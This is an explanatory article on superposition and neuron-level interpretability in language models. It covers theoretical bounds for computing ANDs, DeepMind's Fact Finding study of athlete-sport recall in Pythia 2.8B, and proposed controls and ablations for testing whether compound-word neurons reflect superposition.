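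Such formulas describe how the number of neurons grows, but are little use for estimating the number needed in layers of realistic size. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, $\log_2^8 m$ is about 25 billion. At an error of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons if we ignore unknown constants, which is more than the 500 billion pairs. The bigram estimate above is much smaller because only two inputs are ever active and a threshold at half the true score tolerates larger errors.

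*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* considers a task closer to what a language model must do. The network computes a chosen list of $M$ ANDs instead of all pairs, and its inputs and outputs are both in superposition. The paper proves that on the order of $\sqrt{M}\log M$ neurons are enough when at most two inputs are active, as with bigrams. It also proves that a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{M \log M}$ neurons, which is only slightly fewer.

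The lower bound comes from counting the bits that the weights must store. The same $M$ ANDs can be assigned to the $M$ outputs in $M!$ orders, and the weights must encode which order applies. For a million phrases, this takes $\log_2((10^6)!)$, or about 18.5 million bits. A layer that connects $n$ neurons to $n$ others has $n^2$ weights, so $n$ must grow roughly as the square root of the number of bits. One MLP layer of Pythia 1B has about 34 million weights, so the bound does not rule out a million phrases in a single layer.

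The order matters because later layers must identify which phrase is present. The bound applies to a network design that can be set up for any list. A particular list could need fewer bits if it had a pattern, but compound words have little pattern to exploit, since the words "social" and "security" don't predict what the phrase means.

The matching construction generalizes the six-neuron design. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons and connects both of its inputs to that set. It then averages over each set and writes the results into a new shared code. Both steps are linear, so a single matrix can do them, and the network never needs a separate neuron for each AND. Further ReLU steps push small values to 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1. This removes the errors completely, so the network can repeat the process through any number of layers.

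The construction also handles words that appear in many phrases. Only inputs that appear in at most $M^{1/4}$ ANDs, or about 32 for a list of a million, use the sets assigned to those ANDs. More common inputs get their own random sets, which they use with all their partners. In English, a word such as "new" would be in this second group.

Shi and colleagues explain that the two papers consider different tasks, so the number of neurons needed for all pairs can grow more slowly than the second paper's lower bound without contradicting it. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the neurons' input weights don't have to record which pairs to compute. A language model that needs only "social security" and a million other phrases still has to store which phrases those are, for instance in the weights that read out the neurons.

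The first paper shows that deep networks with $n$ neurons per layer can imitate logical circuits about $n^{1.5}$ wide, and the second raises that width to nearly $n^2$. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the higher figure to applying a threshold after each stage. Shi and colleagues argue that exact readout can't be the whole explanation, because any linear readout with an error below one half also becomes exact after a threshold.

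*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives precise constants for the related problem of how many dimensions a vector needs if one threshold layer is to read all pairwise ANDs from it. With $k$ of $m$ features active and $k$ growing much more slowly than $m$, about $2k \log m$ dimensions are enough to make every answer correct with high probability. Reducing the expected number of errors to zero takes twice as many, because ANDs share features and a rare input can therefore cause many errors at once and raise the average. Both figures assume the best choice of threshold. Each AND has its own readout unit, so the result is about storage in the residual stream and does not reduce the number of neurons needed to compute the ANDs.

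### Do trained networks find such codes?

These constructions show what suitable weights could do, but training might not find such weights. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, tested whether it does, using a small network with 16 binary inputs, 16 neurons and one output. They paired the inputs at random and trained the network to detect when both inputs in at least one pair were on.

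The network learned overlapping sets of neurons much like those in the six-neuron design. Inputs 3 and 11, which formed a pair, both had positive weights on the same six neurons. Neuron 4 responded to four different pairs, including this one and the pair of inputs 0 and 4, so it could not distinguish a real pair from the hybrid of inputs 3 and 4. The other neurons could, because the sets for inputs 3 and 4 shared only two neurons.

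Unlike the six-neuron design, the network also had some neurons with negative output weights, whose activity counted as evidence against a pair. One of them responded strongly to the hybrid of inputs 3 and 4 and canceled the remaining false signal. It responded much less to inputs 3 and 11, because their weights on it had opposite signs.

This network had plenty of neurons, with 16 for eight pairs. Adler and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that solutions with overlapping sets greatly outnumber those with dedicated neurons, so training is more likely to find an overlapping one. In a harder test, they trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons on increasingly long lists of four-input ANDs. Errors began when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons, far below the roughly quadratic capacity that the theory allows. The conditions were difficult because the networks had only 32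 inputs, so each input had to take part in more ANDs as the lists grew.

A network trained on a different task did compute more features than it had neurons. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, of which two were active on average. When trained with the usual squared error, the network computed the ReLU perfectly for half of the inputs and ignored the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Powers of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of solution as the fourth.

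Each feature in that solution used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To check that the choice of neurons identifies the feature, the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto the neurons of another feature that used the same number of neurons. In every case, the network's strongest output was then the second feature. They also built networks by hand from artificial sets of five neurons, chosen to overlap little. The best of these had a loss only 12 percent higher than the trained network's, whereas computing half the features perfectly and ignoring the others gave a loss about 28 times as high.

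The network in an earlier version of this experiment also appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons, but Shi and colleagues recount that a later analysis traced the advantage to an unintended linear term in the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed that term. Their result still doesn't show what happens in language models, which learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that falls as they assign more probability to the correct next token. Bigrams should be easier to fit into shared neurons than the features in this experiment, which had continuous values and could be active at the same time.

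## How do models look up facts about people whose names span several tokens?

Small networks can learn to compute more features than they have neurons, but a language model may use its neurons differently. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda and colleagues tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced this to five MLP layers but could not explain how those layers retrieve the sport.

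### Why athletes

To recall an athlete's sport, a model has to combine the tokens of the name and then retrieve a fact about that person, because the first or last name alone is usually not enough to determine the sport.

Nanda and colleagues also expected a model to share neurons heavily for this task. Training rewards compressing facts because there are always more worth knowing. Facts about different people also rarely interfere because, as with bigrams, two different names don't normally end at the same token position.

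Sports were a practical choice because they provided many examples of each answer. The Google DeepMind team started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata who play baseball, basketball or American football. They used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that did the task well, and kept the 1,500 athletes whose correct sport the model predicted with more than 50 percent probability. Each prompt began with the fact that Tiger Woods plays golf, which showed the model what kind of answer to give without favoring any of the three sports.

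Selecting athletes this way can include lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random for 1,000 unknown athletes, it would be right about 333 times. The 50 percent threshold reduces the problem because the model also had to be fairly confident.

### Tracing the circuit

The team worked backwards, starting at the last token of the prompt. They replaced each attention head's and MLP layer's direct contribution to the output, one at a time, with its contribution for an athlete in another sport. Only a few components mattered much. The most important heads mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name, so the vector at that token must already encode the sport.

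Head 20 in layer 16 was the most important attention head. It reads the sport from the name and adds it at the end of the prompt. It also adds a signal at the name itself, and the next five most important heads read that signal.

Once a head's attention is fixed on one position, it only multiplies the vector there by a matrix. The team could therefore build a linear probe for the sport directly from the model's weights, without training it:

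$$\text{score}_s = u_s^\top W_{OV}\,(h - \bar h)$$

Here $h$ is the vector at the last token of the name, $\bar h$ is its average over athletes, $W_{OV}$ is the head's matrix, and $u_s$ holds the output weights for the word "baseball", "basketball" or "football". When this probe replaced everything the model does from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. (The 100 percent follows from the way the team selected the athletes.)

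The same probe was already about 90 percent accurate when applied after layer 6, and it improved little after layer 8. The team thinks later MLP layers mostly strengthen the signal. Accuracy fell only a little when the prompt contained just the name, so the model looks up the sport even when nothing in the text suggests that the sport will be needed. This fits the team's other finding that early layers depend mostly on nearby tokens.

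The lookup depends on attention mainly in layers 0 and 1. Removing the attention output of either layer severely impaired the lookup, but replacing the attention outputs of all later layers with their averages did little harm. After layer 1, a stack of MLP layers working on a single vector does the rest of the lookup.

| Version of the circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% |
| Linear probe in place of everything from layer 16 | 98% |
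| Also without context or attention after layer 1, read after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, read after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, with the output of MLP 1 replaced by its average | 81% |

For athletes whose names have exactly two tokens, the team could simplify the first two layers as well. They fixed the attention patterns so that these no longer varied with the name. The result, which they call the effective model, is

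$$h_1 = E_{\text{first}}(\text{Michael}) + E_{\text{last}}(\text{Jordan}) + c$$

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \ell = 2, \dots, 6$$

with the sport read from $h_6$ by a linear probe. $E_{\text{first}}$ and $E_{\text{last}}$ are lookup tables with one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and $c$ is a constant. The table for surnames combines the token's embedding with the output of MLP 0, which in Pythia depends only on the current token. The table for first names contains what the attention heads of layers 0 and 1 copy from the previous position. The two tables use different parts of the space, so the model can distinguish Duncan as a first name from Duncan as a surname.

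The effective model predicts the right sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes. A probe trained on the sum $h_1$ alone is right for about 50 percent of new names, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Most of the difference must come from the five MLP layers, which have about 10,000 neurons each.

This problem was much simpler than the team's original one. The input is the sum of two token vectors and a constant, and the output is one of three sports. The team took the weights from an ordinary language model rather than training a small network for the purpose.

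### Two hypotheses

The Google DeepMind team tested two accounts of how the five layers work, both in deliberately strong forms. The simpler one, single-step detokenization, resembles the six-neuron code for bigrams. In this account, each neuron computes an AND directly on the name tokens to detect its own set of athletes, then adds all the facts the model stores about them to the residual stream. A neuron that responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan therefore adds some facts about Duncan when the name is Jordan's. But every athlete activates many neurons, each with a different set of athletes, so the correct facts add up while the errors largely cancel.

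In the alternative, hash and lookup, early layers convert each name into a vector almost perpendicular to the vectors for all other names, including those that share a token with it. This resembles a hash function, which turns similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. Later layers then use the hashed vectors to look up facts.

Hashing lets one neuron detect several players without also responding to hybrids of their names. Suppose that the hashed vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, $q_{MJ}$ and $q_{TD}$, have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to the vectors for the hybrids Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A neuron with input weights $q_{MJ} + q_{TD}$ then receives 1 for each real player and 0 for each hybrid. No neuron that reads the sum of the tokens can do this. After hashing, one neuron could in principle detect every baseball player the model has stored facts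 about, and another could detect every player on a Chicago team.

### Evidence against a single step

If every neuron reads the name tokens directly, the five layers could work without one another's outputs. To test this, the team replaced what one MLP layer passes to another with its average, while leaving the first layer's contribution to later attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, most of all when the replaced connection started at MLP 2.

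This is not quite conclusive, because MLP 2 might, for example, just double the vector for the surname. Later layers would have adapted to the doubled vector and would perform worse without it, even though MLP 2 had done nothing to combine the two names.

The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons supply every fact about a person. The team found nine facts that the model knows about Michael Jordan. One neuron at a time, they replaced the activation at "Jordan" with that neuron's average over all the athletes and measured how much the probability of each correct answer changed. How much a neuron mattered for one fact was mostly unrelated to how much it mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympics, possibly because both answers are years. The test covered only one athlete, and replacing activations one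 neuron at a time can mislead if other neurons compensate.

The third test used the non-linear excess, which measures how far a quantity behaves like an AND of two tokens. The team added up the excess created by each neuron's own GELU, weighted by the neuron's direct effect on head 20 in layer 16. At the median, this sum was about 23 percent of the total excess reaching the sport probe through that head. Many neurons that influence the head must therefore receive an AND that earlier layers already computed.

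The team considers this strong evidence but warns against relying on it too much, because the measure takes differences of differences and they made many subjective choices in designing it. Together, the three tests make the single-step account very hard to defend. They don't show that names have separate neurons, since a computation spread over several layers can also use the same neurons for many names.

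### Evidence against pure hashing

A pure hash would scramble the names without adding information about sports, so the sport should become readable only when the lookup begins. The team trained a new probe after each layer on 80 percent of the names and tested it on the rest, over ten random splits. Accuracy improved fairly smoothly through the supposed hashing layers, although it rose more sharply between layers 4 and 5.

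Pure hashing should also treat known and unknown names alike. But when the team made unknown names by recombining the athletes' first names and surnames, the known names produced larger MLP outputs, even in MLP 1, which the effective model leaves out.

One prediction did hold up. If the early layers break up the sum of the two tokens, swapping the surnames of two athletes should change the total of their outputs. For the output $f$ of a layer, the team measured

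$$\frac{\lVert f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) - f(\text{Michael Duncan}) - f(\text{Tim Jordan})\rVert}{\lVert f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) - f(U) - f(V)\rVert}$$

where $U$ and $V$ are arbitrary unknown names. The ratio is 0 if $f$ just adds a term for each token. It is close to 1 if the two hybrids resemble the real players no more than arbitrary strangers do.

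The ratio was between 0.6 and 0.7 for most of the MLP layers. Any nonlinear layer would give a ratio above 0, but layers with randomly shuffled weights reached only 0.2 to 0.4. Training therefore seems to have made the layers better at separating names that share a token. The ratio for the residual stream rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6. Swapping the surnames of unknown people gave much the same result, as hashing predicts.

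The team settled on a weaker version in which early layers mostly separate the names but also start to add information about the sport, which later layers reinforce. They admit this version is extremely hard to falsify. Almost any process that gradually turns a pair of names into a sport over five layers would fit it.

### The baseball neuron

One neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, did have a recognizable role. It is usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.893. Head 20 in layer 16 reads the neuron's output and raises the probability of "baseball".

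When the team replaced the neuron's activation with its average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. This means the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct answer fell from about 85 to 75 percent. The model therefore still usually gives the right answer without its most notable neuron.

The neuron partly amplifies what earlier layers have computed, since its input and output weights point in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.456). But it must also use other information about the players, because its AUROC fell only from 0.887 to 0.83 when the team removed that direction and two others linked to baseball from its input.

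Outside the data set of athletes, the neuron is less selective. In news articles it fires in baseball contexts and somewhat for other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also fires on "External" in "External links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping". These cases suggest that the neuron is polysemantic, though the team did not investigate them in detail.

Nanda and colleagues could not localize the rest of the lookup to particular neurons, or even to a single layer. When they removed neurons one at a time, they found some that matter more than others, but no small group that explains how the model looks up an athlete's sport.

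### Is there anything simpler to find?

The team judged that they had mostly failed at their ambitious goal and gave up after six or seven person-months of work. In hindsight, they were not very surprised, because recalling a person's sport is largely memorization.

Their argument starts from tasks that have a general rule. A network that has learned to add long numbers, for instance, probably represents the carried digit somewhere, and a researcher can look for it. No such rule determines which sport an athlete plays. Apart from weak clues such as the cultural origin of a name, knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model work out that George Brett plays baseball. Before the model represents the sport, then, researchers may find nothing meaningful except the names themselves and an incomplete version of the answer. The computation in between could amount to a large lookup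 table, stored in the weights in whatever way training happened to find.

The team also trained networks of one or two MLP layers to assign random labels to pairs of integers, so that they could study memorization without the complications of a language model. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the team knew all the data and could produce as much as they liked.

The argument is a good reason not to expect readable intermediate steps, but it doesn't rule them out. For a model that knows nine facts about Michael Jordan, "this is Michael Jordan" would be a useful intermediate step. The six-neuron code also only memorizes a list, yet anyone who knows which neurons belong to which bigram can read it. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found that training can produce codes of this kind in small networks.

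MLPs can also store facts efficiently by a method that people understand. Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) describes how to construct MLPs that map keys to stored facts, and reports that transformers can learn to use them. For some sets of embeddings, the storage these MLPs need for $F$ facts grows in proportion to $F \log F$ bits, the same rate as the theoretical minimum. The logarithm appears because each key requires enough bits to pick one of $F$ possible answers, which is about 20 bits when there are a million. Efficient storage therefore doesn't require an unreadable network, though training may still arrive at a less orderly solution.

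The data may also have been part of the difficulty. Nanda and colleagues point out that they had only 1,500 facts to explain about 50,000 neurons, so many different accounts of the weights would fit. With so few facts, their experiment also can't show that the facts outnumber the neurons. They expect that Pythia 2.8B stores more than 50,000 facts, but they did not count them.

They recommended treating the early MLP layers as a "multi-token embedding", a table that supplies a vector for each known name, as the ordinary embedding does for each token. Researchers could then study what the vectors contain and how later layers use them, without explaining how the model computes them. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the whole Google DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year.

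### Facts as sums of meaningful parts

Later layers have proved easier to interpret. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, asked how Pythia 2.8B gets from an enriched name to an answer. The model's score for each possible next token is, apart from a scaling factor, a sum over its components:

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_c u_t \cdot o_c$$

Here $o_c$ is the output of component $c$ at the last position and $u_t$ holds the output weights for token $t$. Each term shows how much one component directly raises or lowers the score of one answer. An attention head's output is a sum over the positions it reads from, so the researchers could also split each head's contribution into the part that comes from the subject's name and the part that comes from the question.

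For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found heads that read the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, such as Italy and Rome. Other heads read the words "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also raise the scores of many answers of the right type. Invented numbers show how the contributions combine:

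| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads that read "country of" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The two groups of heads single out Italy only when their outputs are added together. Some subject heads add the same attributes whatever the question is. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" even in the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The relation heads hardly depend on the subject. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from other prompts, performance did not fall on average. Preliminary results suggest that such heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

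The arithmetic resembles that of the three "social security" neurons, but those neurons are each ambiguous alone, while the heads' contributions make sense individually, as attributes of the Colosseum or as names of countries. This is closer to composition, as in the green square example, than to a code in which unrelated phrases share neurons. Chughtai and colleagues assume that the early lookup happens and explain only how the model uses its result.

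In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap extended this kind of analysis to individual neurons. They list *Fact Finding* and the work of Chughtai's team among the reasons researchers came to see facts as spread over too many neurons to follow. Here too, they looked at what each neuron adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* explains that a given neuron's contribution is always a multiple of one fixed vector, however varied the texts that activate the neuron.

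One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raises the score of "John" in text about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its output has one clear function, which an automated description of its activating texts missed entirely.

Shone and Dunlap changed neurons' activations to test which neurons facts depend on. The model usually got a fact wrong only after they changed many neurons, which agrees with *Fact Finding*. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap consider facts distributed but still readable. How much this explains depends on how loosely one defines "related", since basketball, Chicago and the 1990s are all related to Michael Jordan.

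Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and they used neurons to trace circuits through a model. This is another reason to doubt that neurons are too tangled to be useful. However, the result only compares neurons with autoencoder features, so a circuit that is equally sparse in both may still contain many neurons.

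### Is this superposition?

If neurons stand for concepts such as "basketball" and "Chicago", a model can represent far more facts than it has neurons without superposition. One hundred such neurons can form 161,700 different combinations of three. This weakens the argument that a model must use superposition because it stores facts about more people than it has neurons. Neurons that stand for concepts would also explain why different facts about Michael Jordan depended on different neurons.

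But the model still has to activate the right combination of neurons for each person. A neuron that adds "basketball" must fire for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan but not for most other people with similar names, and knowing what the neuron adds does not explain how it distinguishes them. The "John" neuron is in the 28th of 32 layers or so, where one would expect neurons to promote particular words, whereas the athlete lookup is largely complete by layer 6 of Pythia.

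Both accounts can also be true of the same neuron. Suppose a neuron detects 50 basketball players through overlapping combinations of names, makes some errors, and always adds "basketball". If the relevant features are the 50 people, the neuron shares its capacity among them, as in superposition, but if the relevant feature is "plays basketball", the neuron has a single meaning. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing whether the model first represents each person separately or goes straight from the name to the attributes.

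The Google DeepMind team tried to find such person-specific information. They removed from each athlete's vector the part that could be written as a weighted sum of the other athletes' vectors, then tested whether the baseball neuron still responded to what was left. It did, with an AUROC of about 0.60, which at first seemed to show that the neuron uses information unique to each player. They later realized that the method can leave behind some of what the players have in common. If every baseball player's vector contains a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, a weighted sum of 1,500 such vectors in 2,560 dimensions may not reproduce that direction exactly, so some of it remains. The experiment therefore could not distinguish a neuron that recognizes individual players from one that amplifies a signal they all share.

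## Could the same findings arise without superposition?

The compound-word neurons in Pythia raise doubts like those about the baseball neuron. Each phrase activates several neurons, and each neuron fires for many phrases. Superposition would produce this pattern, but other causes could produce much of it too.

### Are there more features than neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia 1B for 21 compound words, but each layer has 8,192 neurons, about 390 times as many, so these compounds alone do not show that features outnumber neurons. They argue that features do outnumber neurons because internet text is so varied, and give the people GPT-3 has information about as an example. They add that weighted sums of token embeddings could not hold all this information, so a nonlinear step must recognize the names.

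The example is convincing only if the model represents each person as a separate feature. As with the athletes, the model might map a name directly to shared concepts such as "basketball" and "Chicago".

Counting n-grams can also overstate how many features a neuron represents. A neuron that responds to any of 30 first words followed by any of 30 second words fires for 900 bigrams. If later layers use only the fact that one of the 900 is present, the neuron has detected one feature.

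The case for superposition also depends on which neurons are counted. The published compound-word examples come from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B, which together have 24,576 neurons. If each layer handled different phrases, the three could represent more than 24,000 phrases with one neuron each. Gurnee and colleagues say that models almost certainly spread features over several layers, and that their own analysis ignored this complication.

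A simple identity shows what one would have to measure. Let $F$ be the number of features in a layer and $N$ the number of neurons. If the average feature uses $u$ neurons and the average neuron serves $s$ features, then

$$F \times u = N \times s$$

because both sides count the same pairs of a feature and a neuron. Features therefore outnumber neurons exactly when $s$ is greater than $u$. In the small network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained to compute 100 functions, there were 50 neurons, each neuron served 10.9 features on average, and each feature used 5.5 neurons. The identity gives 99 features, which is right apart from rounding.

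Nobody knows $s$ or $u$ for Pythia. If a compound uses three neurons, superposition requires the average neuron to help represent more than three features. If it uses 50, as the long tail of good neurons for each compound might suggest, the average neuron must help represent more than 50. Neuron 111 fires for many phrases, but some of these activations may be errors that later layers ignore.

Researchers could avoid testing every phrase by sampling. For example, they could draw 500 bigrams at random from a list of the 100,000 most common and test whether a layer of Pythia 1B represents each one separately. If the layer represented more than 41 of them, the estimate for the whole list would exceed 8,192. To rule out chance, the sample would have to be somewhat larger or the result well above 41.

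### Could the neurons stand for parts of the meaning?

A feature that takes several neurons to detect may be made up of simpler features that each have their own neuron. For example, "athlete" could be the union of features for different sports. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which could be the intersection of features for living people, women and soccer players. They found individual neurons that track a person's gender and whether the person is alive.

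Checking which neurons fire together identifies a union, but it can't separate an intersection from superposition:

| How three neurons represent a feature | Neurons that fire for one example | What else activates each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Usually one | Other examples of the same narrower feature |
| Intersection | All three | Other things that share one property |
| Superposition | All three | Unrelated things |

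The three "social security" neurons fire together, so they are not a union, and they don't simply represent the two words, but they could represent other properties. Suppose one neuron detected government programs, another payments to retired people, and a third things that Americans apply for. All three would fire for "social security" and stay mostly inactive for "national security" and "social media". Each would also fire for many other phrases, but only "social security" and a few closely related phrases would activate all three strongly.

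The published histograms can't rule out that the phrases activating each neuron have something in common, because they put all other text into one category. Someone would have to read the phrases and judge, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. They call a neuron faceted, rather than polysemantic, if it fires for different things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. Neuron 111 looks polysemantic by this standard, since "prime factors" and "International Coven" have no obvious connection.

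Olah explains why a successful linear probe doesn't settle whether a network uses superposition. If a network has sixteen neurons, one for each combination of four colors and four shapes, a probe can detect "red" by adding the activations of the four neurons for red shapes, although no part of the network represents red as such. At the other extreme, four neurons that are each on or off have sixteen possible patterns, enough to give every combination its own. A linear probe then can't generally detect a color or a shape.

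The four-neuron code works only if one object appears at a time. If features can occur in any combination, each combination needs its own pattern, so $m$ on-off neurons can store only $m$ features. Only one bigram can occur at a given position, so bigrams suit a denser code like the four-neuron one. A model could therefore store bigrams in superposition, but it could still represent many phrases by properties they share. Olah also gives an example that mixes the two strategies: neurons A and B together mean "green", D and E together mean "square", and each neuron helps represent more than one color or more than one shape.

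Testing a neuron on new phrases would be better than reading lists of phrases that activate it. A neuron that detects government programs should respond to one that the model has rarely seen, provided the text makes clear what it is, while a neuron that detects a memorized list of unrelated phrases should not, except by accident.

### Are the neurons copies of one another?

Several neurons might carry the same signal, which would make the layer more reliable without letting it represent more features. Summing the outputs of three such neurons would triple the signal. If their noise is independent, the noise would grow by a factor of only $\sqrt{3}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 1.73 times as high. Better detection from summing neurons is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

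Exact copies, however, should make the same mistakes. If one other phrase activated all three neurons more strongly than "social security" did, their sum would also be higher for that phrase. The sum works well, so the neurons' strongest false alarms must fall mostly on different phrases, which is good evidence against exact copies.

Partial redundancy is harder to exclude. A layer of 8,192 neurons could represent only 163 compounds if each had 50 neurons to itself, but far more if those neurons also served many other phrases. Redundancy and superposition can therefore occur together, as in the six-neuron code.

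Sparse probes can miss redundant neurons, so Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the chosen neurons and probing again until the remaining neurons no longer predict the feature well. This would show how many neurons carry the information. Recording what else activates each of these neurons would show whether they are copies of one another.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from rotated features, from redundancy or from a shortage of neurons. They also describe how polysemanticity can arise by chance, when the random initial weights happen to favor the same neuron for several features. Pressure towards sparse activations, or noise during training, can then keep the features together even when there are enough neurons to separate them.

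### How well would random neurons do?

In the comparison of selection methods, a probe on a single randomly chosen neuron reached an average F1 of 0.573. A probe that always predicted the positive class would average about 0.33, given the share of positive examples in the data sets.

The random score probably overestimates chance because it uses the best layer for each feature. Gurnee and colleagues also say that all their experiments began by keeping only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference. If this applied to the random choices too, the "random" neurons in Pythia 1B came from the most promising eighth of the layer. The average also covers many kinds of feature, so it doesn't show what random neurons score on compound words.

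But the comparison is too easy in another respect, because the researchers chose the best compound-word neurons from thousands of candidates. Those neurons should be compared with the best of thousands of random neurons. A simplified calculation shows how good the best random neurons could be.

Suppose a layer receives equally clear signals about the current word and the previous one, but its input weights are random. Each neuron then adds a random term for the previous word to a random term for the current one. If a neuron's threshold is just below its value for "social security", then "social policy" wrongly activates it only if "policy" has a larger term than "security", and "national security" does so only if "national" has a larger term than "social".

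Let $r$ be the share of near misses that cause false alarms. Half of the near misses share the first word and half the second, so $r$ is the average of two random ranks, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among $N$ neurons, about $2r^2N$ will have a false-alarm rate of $r$ or less when $r$ is small. As one passage in five contains the compound, a neuron that catches every case has

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.2}{2 \times 0.2 + 0.8r} = \frac{1}{1 + 2r}$$

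This gives the following scores for layers of different sizes:

| Neurons in the layer | F1 of the best random neuron | F1 of the 50th best |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (smallest Pythia model) | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 8,192 (Pythia 1B) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 16,384 (largest Pythia model) | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Under these assumptions, selection alone would produce neurons that separate "social security" almost perfectly from its near misses, and the best score would hardly change with model size. Random neurons would also fire for many unrelated n-grams. These are three of the main findings about compound words, so none of them by itself shows that the neurons learned to detect these phrases.

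Real scores for random neurons would be lower, because other words in the passage add noise. An untrained model would also lack the clear signal about the previous word, because its attention is spread roughly evenly over the text. In a 24-token passage, "social" would account for only about 1/24 of what attention adds.

Some evidence suggests that training does more than this. Real neurons detected compounds better than random mixtures of neurons did, though these mixtures are a weaker comparison than random neurons because each adds up noise from the whole layer. In the athlete experiments, trained MLP layers separated names that share a token much better than layers with shuffled weights did.

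In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 dictionary entries based on the text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the entry.

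The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the gap between them was wider in the smaller models. In a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores were close to chance. An untrained network can evidently yield entries with clear descriptions, as long as each token always has the same vector.

But the entries from random models were simpler. They tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. This suggests that a fully random network would do poorly on compound words, which depend on two tokens. The comparison doesn't establish this, because Heap and colleagues sampled dictionary entries and didn't look for the best detector of a chosen phrase.

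Two controls would show how much of the probes' success is due to chance. The first is to run the compound-word probes on Pythia with its trained attention layers but random MLP weights, so that the neurons receive a real signal about the previous word. The second is to probe the trained model for arbitrary pairs such as "credit policy", with near misses built in the same way. If the best neurons for arbitrary pairs score as well as those for "credit card", a high score is little evidence of what the model has learned.

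### Does the model use these neurons?

Shi and colleagues propose six levels of claim about a feature. The first is that the activations contain information about the feature, and the second is that a given type of decoder can read that information accurately. The third is that researchers have found the feature's own direction. The fourth is that replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the model's behavior, and the fifth is that changing the feature changes behavior in the expected way. The sixth is that the explanation correctly predicts the results of new interventions.

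The compound-word results reach the second level, because a sum of a few neurons separates the phrase from other text. The fifth level would require an intervention on these neurons, and the study reports none. Removing single fact neurons had only a small effect, but this doesn't show that they are useless, since even the context neurons mattered little in the largest model. Removing a single compound-word neuron among many could also have an effect too small to notice.

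A better experiment would remove the three "social security" neurons one at a time and then together, and measure how well the model predicts the words after this phrase and others. If the neurons are redundant, removing one should do little and removing all three should do much more. If unrelated phrases share these neurons, predictions after those phrases should also get worse, especially for phrases that share more than one. Phrases that share none should be unaffected. These effects on other phrases would be much more informative than the effect on "social security" alone. If nothing changes for any phrase, later layers probably get the information from somewhere else.

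Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested moving activation values from one feature's neurons to another's, which suggests a second experiment. In Pythia, one could set the "social security" neurons to their average values at the word "security" and give the "blood pressure" neurons the values they normally have for "blood pressure". If later layers identify phrases from these neurons, the model should become more likely to predict words such as "medication".

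The effect might be incomplete because the residual stream would still contain the original tokens. Later layers could use these, or get the same information from neurons the researchers hadn't changed. Making equally large changes to other neurons would show how much any disturbance of that size affects the output.

### What else could explain the weights?

The combination of large input weights and strongly negative biases in early layers is at best indirect evidence of superposition. It could have other causes, and Gurnee and colleagues add that some forms of superposition might not produce it.

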